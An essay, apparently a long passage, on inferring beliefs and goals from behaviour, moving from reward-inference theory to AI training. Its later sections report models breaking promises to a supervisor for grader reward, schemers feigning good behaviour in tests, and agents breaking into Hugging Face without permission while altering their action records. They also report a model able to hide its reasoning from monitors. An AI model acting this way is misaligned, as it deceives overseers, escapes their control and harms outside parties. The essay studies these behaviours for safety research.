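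In one set of three episodes, a person ate at the donut store twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the explanation that she preferred the cafe and had twice given in to temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is too close to an even split to show that most people would read her choices this way, but it suggests that people don't simply count meals.

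### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn if she assumes nothing about how well a person pursues his goals. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose she already knows his whole policy π, so she can predict what he will do in every situation.

They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all his rationality, biases and mistakes, including his false beliefs. A planner and a reward are compatible with his policy π if p(R) = π.

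For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. One such planner always produces π, whatever reward it is given. Paul's behavior therefore can't rule out any desire unless the observer assumes something about his planner.

The table shows five ways to split the policy of a man who runs from tigers and otherwise behaves normally. The "list" is a complete record of what he does in each situation.

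| What Paul wants | How he chooses | What he does near a tiger |
|---|---|---|
| To stay safe | Picks the act that serves this best | Runs |
| Nothing at all | Follows the list | Runs |
| To do whatever is on the list | Picks the act he values most at that moment | Runs |
| To do anything except what is on the list | Picks the act he values least at that moment | Runs |
| To be in danger | Picks the act that serves this worst | Runs |

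The last row comes from putting a minus sign in front of both halves of the first row. Let −R be the reward function that reverses every score, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its reverse. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A person who wants the opposite of what we want, but always chooses the action least likely to achieve it, behaves exactly as we do.

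### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would reject the last four rows as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reaction by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can produce the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
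2. The three rows that mention the list, or want nothing, need only a program for the policy and a few more instructions. They are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. The row with the reversed planner and reward needs only two minus signs more than the first row, so it is about as simple as the first row.
4. The first row, if it is to describe a real person, has to specify which of his acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. It is therefore probably more complex than the rows based on the list.

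A preference for simplicity would then favor the empty explanations over the sensible one, and would give no reason to choose between the sensible one and its reverse. The effect could be large. If each extra binary digit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation 20 digits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express the instructions briefly. They would fail in a language designed to make the sensible explanation short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a full account of human error would need a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include the size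 of each effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine the answer.

Mistakes here can lead someone acting on Paul's behalf to harm him. A helper who accepted the last row would lead him to tigers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Without assumptions about the planner, the helper can't rule out that reward function.

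### Paul and the reversed planner

The man in the last row resembles the Paul who wants a tiger to eat him, but he needs no false beliefs. He wants to be in danger and knows that running will take him to safety. He runs because running is the worst way to get what he wants.

The reversed planner also avoids the problem that starved Law's counter-inductive hominid, who went wrong whenever his plan had the wrong number of steps. The reversed planner understands every link between means and end correctly and reverses only the final ranking of complete plans. A plan of any length therefore involves only one reversal, which the reversed desire cancels.

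A natural objection is that a state can't be a desire for danger if it keeps a man out of danger all his life. This rule seems right, and Law uses the same sort of rule to limit what a belief can be about. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption, an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. They think people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes.

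The rule excludes the reversed man but doesn't settle more ordinary cases. Someone who smokes every day and says she wants to quit may strongly want to quit but fail to act on it, or she may prefer to smoke. Evolution helps somewhat with the extreme cases, since a reversed planner and reversed desires would have had to arise together, but it helps much less with the smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could derive human goals from what was useful to our ancestors, because human goals differ from what evolution selected for.

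One of their examples combines a belief with a desire just as Plantinga does. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Alice calls either way, even though the two desires are exact opposites. An observer could distinguish the two explanations by finding out whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

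Skalse and Abate give a general condition for when a wrong assumption about the planner does no harm. The agent must behave as the observer's model would predict for some reward function equivalent to the agent's real one. The reversed man fails this condition in the worst way, since he behaves exactly as a rational man with the opposite reward would. The observer's model fits all the data, so she cannot tell from the data that she is wrong.

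### Watching an agent in many environments

If the observer assumes that Paul plans well, watching him in new environments helps a great deal. Suppose the cave floods, and he can now spend the night at the river. If only the cave matters to him and walking is tiring, he will stay in the clearing. If he enjoys reaching the river, he will go there. Before the flood, the observer could not tell these two reward functions apart.

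Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method. They set aside differences between reward functions that don't affect which behavior is optimal, such as doubling every reward, and resolve the remaining ambiguity by observing the agent in new environments. An observer who can choose any environments needs on the order of log(d/ε) of them to identify a reward function on d states to within an error of ε. For an error of 0.01, going from 100 states to 10,000 raises log(d/ε) by only half.

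A simple case shows why the number can be so small. Suppose the observer wants to know how much Paul values a night under a tree, on a scale from 0 for the tiger's den to 1 for the cave. She builds one path to the tree and another that leads to the cave with probability q and to the den otherwise. If Paul takes the path to the tree when q is 0.5, the tree is worth at least 0.5 to him. She can then try 0.75, and each choice halves the remaining range. Ten choices narrow it to less than a thousandth.

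The method works only if Paul knows q. If he is indifferent when q is 0.8, the observer will conclude the tree is worth 0.8. But if he thinks the second path leads to the cave only 60 percent of the time, the tree is worth 0.6 to him. Amin and Singh assume an agent who behaves optimally in each environment, which excludes such mistakes. The reversed man would pass every test too, and the observer would conclude that he loved the cave and hated the den.

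Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reach a similar result with fewer environments in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Their agents usually take the best action but sometimes take worse ones, and the more a mistake would cost, the less often they make it. The frequencies therefore contain information about how much better one action is than another. With the amount of noise set to 1, the reward for action a in state s is:

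r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the states a can lead to)

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, and V(s) is how well the agent can expect to do from state s. The observer can see π but not V, and in a single environment any V gives a reward function that fits the behavior. If she also sees the agent in an environment with different dynamics or a different discount rate, she gets another set of equations for the same rewards. Two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward.

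The average in the formula uses the true dynamics, so if the agent is wrong about where an action leads, the observer will attribute the resulting behavior to the reward. The observer also has to know the form of the noise, and the agent must want the same things in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to several experts who act in different environments, but it also requires them to share one reward function.

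These results hold the agent's beliefs fixed and recover only its desires. They are very useful for deciding whether someone likes rivers, but they can't show whether odd belief-desire pairs are common, because they exclude odd beliefs from the start.

### From competence to a model of the world

Other researchers have inferred something like an agent's beliefs from what it can achieve. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that performs a task well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned or is built.

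Suppose Paul's task is to avoid tigers and he runs whenever the grass rustles. This works as long as tigers cause most of the rustling. If the wind picks up, he will often run when there is no tiger. To keep doing well as tigers, wind and grass change, he has to respond to what causes the rustling in each case. An observer could then work out from his responses how he believes tigers, wind and grass are connected.

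Richens and colleagues later proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can use its policy to recover the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

For example, suppose Paul is going to throw 100 spears, and the observer lets him choose between two goals, hitting the target more than k times or hitting it at most k times. He chooses the goal he is more likely to achieve. If he chooses "more than 29" over "at most 29", but "at most 30" over "more than 30", he is acting as though each throw has about a 30 percent chance of hitting. If he only ever tried to hit the target with his next throw, he would need to know which throw was best, but not how likely it was to succeed. This fits another result in the same paper, that an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate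 step doesn't need to learn these probabilities.

The model recovered from goals can contain less information than the one recovered from changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving between states don't always determine which features of a state cause which others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to partially observed and stochastic settings.

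These theorems give Plantinga's critics a more precise version of their point about varied situations. A creature that copes with enough different situations can't be badly wrong about how its actions affect its surroundings, at least in the sense that its behavior must encode a fairly accurate model of those effects. But the theorems assume competence, and Plantinga could reply that survival requires much less than they assume. The theorems also don't apply to mistakes that never affect performance, such as the tribe's belief that God made the tiger.

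Here the observer knows the agent's goal and uses it to recover the agent's model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, assuming the model and recovering the goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their approach with Savage's theorem, which jointly fits beliefs and utilities to choices but gives the wrong beliefs for someone like Hugo.

An observer who used the two methods in turn would only confirm whatever she assumed first. Suppose she assumes that Paul knows running takes him away from tigers. She then infers from his behavior that he wants to be away from them, and from that desire and the same behavior, that he knows where running takes him. If she assumes instead that he thinks running takes him to tigers, she infers that he wants to be near them, and then that he thinks running takes him there.

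An observer can break this circle by considering what the agent perceives. The food-truck model can infer beliefs and desires together because it assumes that the student believes what he sees. Once he has looked behind the building, his next move is evidence of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly remark that, in practice, people could learn what Alice wants by watching her when she knows Bob's cards. Petting Paul can likewise see after each escape that he is nowhere near a tiger. If he keeps running from tigers anyway, an observer can conclude that he probably doesn't want to pet them.

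## What good behavior shows about a trained system's beliefs and goals

Like someone watching Paul, a company that trains an AI model can see behavior and has to work out the reasons for it. A modern language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn one text into another. Developers first adjust the numbers until the network predicts human writing well. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's attempts at tasks.

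Like natural selection, this training affects beliefs and goals only through the behavior they cause. Two networks that produce the same outputs get the same scores, whatever goes on inside them.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use this similarity to predict the motivations of trained models. They call any computation in a network that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab trash when it sees some. If grabbing trash scores well, training strengthens the pattern. A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions the model believes will lead to a certain result, so, like Paul's desires, it produces behavior only in combination with beliefs. They use motivations to predict what a model will do, and don't claim that the network contains anything structured like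 a desire.

### The same score for different reasons

Suppose a model has to write a program that adds two numbers, and one of the grader's tests wrongly requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, but one with a special case for 2 + 2 passes it.

| What the model wants | What it believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To do what its developers want | They want correct code (true) | Writes correct code and fails the test |
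| To do what its developers want | They want it to pass every test, even a wrong one (false) | Adds the special case |
| A high score | The special case will raise its score (true) | Adds the special case |
| Power in the long run | A high score will help keep it in use (true) | Adds the special case |

Training strengthens the last three combinations alike and weakens the first. The second row comes from a footnote in which Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might change a model's beliefs about what its developers want without changing its desire to please them. This row is closest to Plantinga's case, because a false belief leads to the behavior that training selects. It is also the easiest to correct. This model will stop adding the special case if its developers convince it that they don't want one, whereas the models in the last two rows may already know that.

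If the test had been right, all four models would have written the same correct program.

### Explanations of a well-behaved model

Suppose a model behaves well in every test its developers give it, writing correct code and admitting when it can't finish a task. It may want what its developers want. It may want reward and believe that good behavior earns it, which would make it a reward-seeker. Or it may want something else, such as to maximize the number of paperclips in the distant future, and behave well because it thinks it is in a test and wants its developers to deploy it. Mallen and Shlegeris call this last kind of model a schemer.

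These models can have different goals even if all their beliefs are true, whereas Plantinga looked for desires that would make up for false beliefs. Given the theorems of Richens and colleagues about competent agents, a capable model probably has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions, so most of the uncertainty is about its goals.

For the same reason, varied situations don't expose a reward-seeker the way they exposed Petting Paul. In each new situation, a reward-seeker works out what the grader will reward and does that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the reward-seeker will keep behaving well no matter how many situations its developers add.

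Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "kludge" for a model with a separate motive for each kind of task. Such a model might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing people when it chats. It has no suitable motive in an unfamiliar task, much like the version of Paul who needed a new desire for each danger, so training on many different tasks should favor more general goals. But Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use few enough kinds of reward for a kludge to do well.

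The explanations matter because they predict different behavior later. A schemer will try to gain power once it is deployed, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker is more likely to keep doing whatever it expects to score well, though nobody is sure what it would do without a grader. A kludge could do almost anything, depending on its motives, including behaving much as it did in training.

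When the reward is flawed, a model that exploits the flaws scores higher than one with the intended goal. Mallen and Shlegeris still don't conclude that training will eliminate the intended goal, because training seldom pushes a model to the highest possible score. Many models also probably finish training without ever trying certain cheats, so training never rewards those cheats.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

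Researchers had already seen simple systems learn the wrong thing while scoring well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A 2018 study described a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a video game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran skillfully to the right-hand end.

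This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not distinguish the two goals, but moving the coin did.

Højmark and colleagues doubt that the obvious remedy, moving the coin during training as well, will work against a reward-seeker. A model that wants reward and knows that the coin brings reward will get the coin wherever the developers put it. The developers can distinguish its goal from the intended one only in situations where the grader rewards different behavior from what they want. Training on the grader's scores in those situations will favor the reward-seeker.

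### Counting goals

If training doesn't favor any one of several goals that score equally well, we can still try to estimate which is most likely. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a vast number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, since a model would benefit from being trusted whether it wanted paperclips, statues or prime numbers. Far fewer goals are goals of getting reward or of doing what the developers want. This gives some reason to expect a schemer. Carlsmith didn't think the argument was conclusive, and put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for models that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

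Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs in 1,000 pictures and then sees 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label the new pictures, all compatible with perfect answers on the old ones, but only one is entirely correct. Anyone who considered every labeling equally likely would expect the network to get about half the new pictures wrong, but real networks often do far better.

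Counting odd belief-desire pairs didn't show that they were likely, and counting goals doesn't show which goals are likely, for the same reason. Belrose and Pope's example shows that training strongly favors some of the networks that fit the data over others, but not that it favors the intended goal. The agent in the coin game did very well on new levels, as long as the coin was in its usual place.

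Mallen and Shlegeris list the counting argument among several considerations that might make one goal more likely than another. A general goal such as reward may take up less of the network than a collection of narrow ones. A reward-seeker can act a little faster than a schemer, because it doesn't have to work out how reward will eventually serve its real goal. A schemer that only seeks reward during training might gradually lose its other goal and become a reward-seeker. The intended goal may be favored from the start, because developers describe it to the model and the model has learned from human writing. Nobody knows how much weight each of these considerations deserves, so developers need evidence about their particular model.

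### Changing what the model believes

The proofs that choices don't determine beliefs and desires all work by changing both together. Hugo would start to behave differently from Paul if someone could change his odds about the tiger without changing his stakes. Nobody can do this cleanly to a person, but Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, tried to do it with language models.

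The researchers used further training to give a model information about what its grader rewards, rather than telling it directly, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. In one case they report, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. For the training, another language model wrote thousands of fake news articles, memos and academic papers describing a world in which graders have certain preferences, and the researchers trained a copy of the model to predict these texts. The texts described what graders reward but never how AI models respond, so that the copy couldn't just imitate an example.

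Changing one belief turned out to be harder than it sounds. When models learned only that one party liked a certain style of code, they often inferred that other parties liked it too. A model that wanted to please users might then adopt the grader's favorite style because it thought users shared the grader's taste. The researchers dealt with this by setting two parties against each other. In one copy's documents the grader favored a style and the users opposed it, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

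gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the grader opposes it

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. When they swapped the grader's and users' preferences, the model trained to please graders changed how often it used a certain way of building lists by 81 percentage points. The method also identified the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It did less well with the model trained to please users, whose behavior slightly favored the grader's preferences in three of the four sets of tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but also a convenient explanation for the method's clearest failure.

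Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 that were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. Half the copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other half learned the reverse. Models with different goals, such as earning the grader's reward or pleasing OpenAI's leadership, should therefore behave differently in this test.

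| What the model wants | If the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task done | If the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| What leadership wants | Breaks its promise | Keeps its promise |
| Reward | Keeps its promise | Breaks its promise |
| Something else, for which it needs reward | Keeps its promise | Breaks its promise |
| To keep its promises | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise |

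The late version of o3 broke its promise 9 percent of the time in the first condition and 87 percent in the second. The early version broke it 24 and 40 percent of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early one. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late version recalled that leadership counted any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, made the promise and broke it.

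The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before training on any of the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, while those describing a grader that rewards honesty changed it a great deal. A developer who saw only the copy that kept its promise 91 percent of the time might have thought it was honest.

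A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The gap also grew in models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between two ways of writing code, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

These results are strong evidence against the first and last rows of the table for the late version of o3, at least in tasks like these. They are not evidence about the version OpenAI released, which had further training. In some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents, which makes a small gap hard to interpret. The second and third rows predict the same results, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that wants reward from one that uses reward to get something else. Højmark and colleagues accept this and count both as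 reward-seeking.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that might help, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then train the behavior out of it. A model that mainly wants to be deployed will refuse so that it still appears well behaved. A model with the intended goal would also refuse, so a refusal rules out less than an acceptance does.

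### Tests that the model recognizes

The schemer's good behavior depends on its belief that it is being tested, so evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a problem for anyone who relies on good test results.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment that trained models not to break rules covertly. In a large set of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more inclined to think this, and more often when they made it less inclined. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in the models' beliefs about their situation rather than in their goals. Højmark and colleagues add that the training carried over to new situations significantly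 worse when the models were more aware of their graders.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a more direct method the same month. Its researchers found internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompanied thoughts about being tested. When they suppressed this activity, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. This suggests that the model's belief that it was being tested had helped keep it well behaved, though suppressing activity in a network can disturb other processes too.

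A clean record shows less when the model can recognize more of its tests. Suppose a schemer breaks the rules half the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognizes 41 percent of tests, its chance of getting through 100 of them without a violation is less than one in a trillion. If it recognizes 99 percent, the chance is about 61 percent. A schemer could improve its chances further by behaving well whenever it was unsure.

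According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure doesn't measure how many tests Astra can recognize, because a model may recognize a test without showing it, or suspect one where there is none. It also doesn't show that Astra behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to say that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

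### Looking inside

Developers can also look for evidence other than the model's actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and some write openly that they are trying to satisfy a grader. In Højmark and colleagues' study, the two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts from tests designed to bring this out. But they took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of transcripts they took such an action without writing any reasoning about graders.

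A probe is a simple program that learns to detect from a network's internal activity whether the network is representing a certain thing, such as a grader. Probes can sometimes reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such monitoring found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

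A probe that detects thoughts about graders doesn't show that the model wants to please them, since a model might think about its grader only in order to ignore it. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence because it shows that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

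Researchers have also tested whether investigators can discover a goal someone else has hidden in a model. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of the programs that scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that could examine the network and its training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. All four teams knew there was something to find, whereas a developer examining an ordinary model would not know whether there was.

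### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents, which are models that act by themselves on a computer, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking a test of their hacking skills and had no permission to break in. The Decoder repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked.

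Both explanations fit the break-in itself, because Hugging Face might have held solutions or clues about the scorer. METR's evidence comes from what the agents believed.

Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Many agents couldn't do this, because the flaw didn't allow it. Long before the attack, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and reject it if they hadn't used the flaw.

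That belief was apparently false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the flags they had. Agents that wanted to pass and had a true belief about the scorer would have done so and stopped. These agents looked for ways to fool the scorer because they combined the same wish with a false belief. Stolen solutions would have been little use to agents who were already confident that their tasks had none.

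METR also had AI systems read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and list each agent's apparent reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
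| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents had both of the first two reasons, so the table can't show which one explains their behavior. When METR's system assigned each agent one main reason, that reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. Its staff didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and other copies of that model had taken part in the test.

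Although many of the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, METR found no sign that they wanted to disguise their chains of thought. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read them, which makes their written reasons more believable than if they had expected the scorer to read them.

Even if METR is right, understanding the scorer was only a means to something else. The most obvious goal is passing the test, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how this behavior had arisen in training, and its staff couldn't run the main model involved. With access to the model, they could have tried changing its belief about the scorer. If a copy that knew the scorer checked only the flag had submitted its flag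 and stopped, it would probably have been trying to pass. If it had kept investigating the scorer, the researchers would have had to look for another goal.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Fortune reported that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. This evidence may be getting worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, compared with earlier models.

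OpenAI says this finding rests largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to evade its monitors. These tests show that Astra can hide its reasoning from a monitor when asked to, but they don't show that it does so on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says Astra breaks safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Forkast adds that Astra is easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor by its actions alone. That helps with catching an agent that is breaking into a company's systems. It helps much less with working out the agent's motive, because METR's two explanations gave different reasons for the same break-in.

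### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Natural selection can't favor a true belief over a false one that leads to the same behavior, but developers can, because they have methods that nobody could use on Paul's ancestors. If a probe or an audit shows that a model behaves well for a bad reason, they can discard it even though its behavior has been perfect. They can also choose the situations a model encounters, and give opposite beliefs to two otherwise identical copies.

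These advantages can weaken with use. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes their tests may end up with one that is good at recognizing tests, and they think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expect readings of a network's internal activity to remain more reliable, since a model can't deliberately control what that activity looks like. These readings can still be wrong, for example if a probe has learned to detect the wrong thing.

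The developers' task is also harder because a language model, unlike Paul's ancestors, can know about the process that selects it. It can know that it is in training, what its grader looks for and what developers do with models that fail. It can therefore behave well because it knows that developers are selecting for good behavior. Paul's ancestors didn't know about natural selection, so they didn't run from tigers for that reason.
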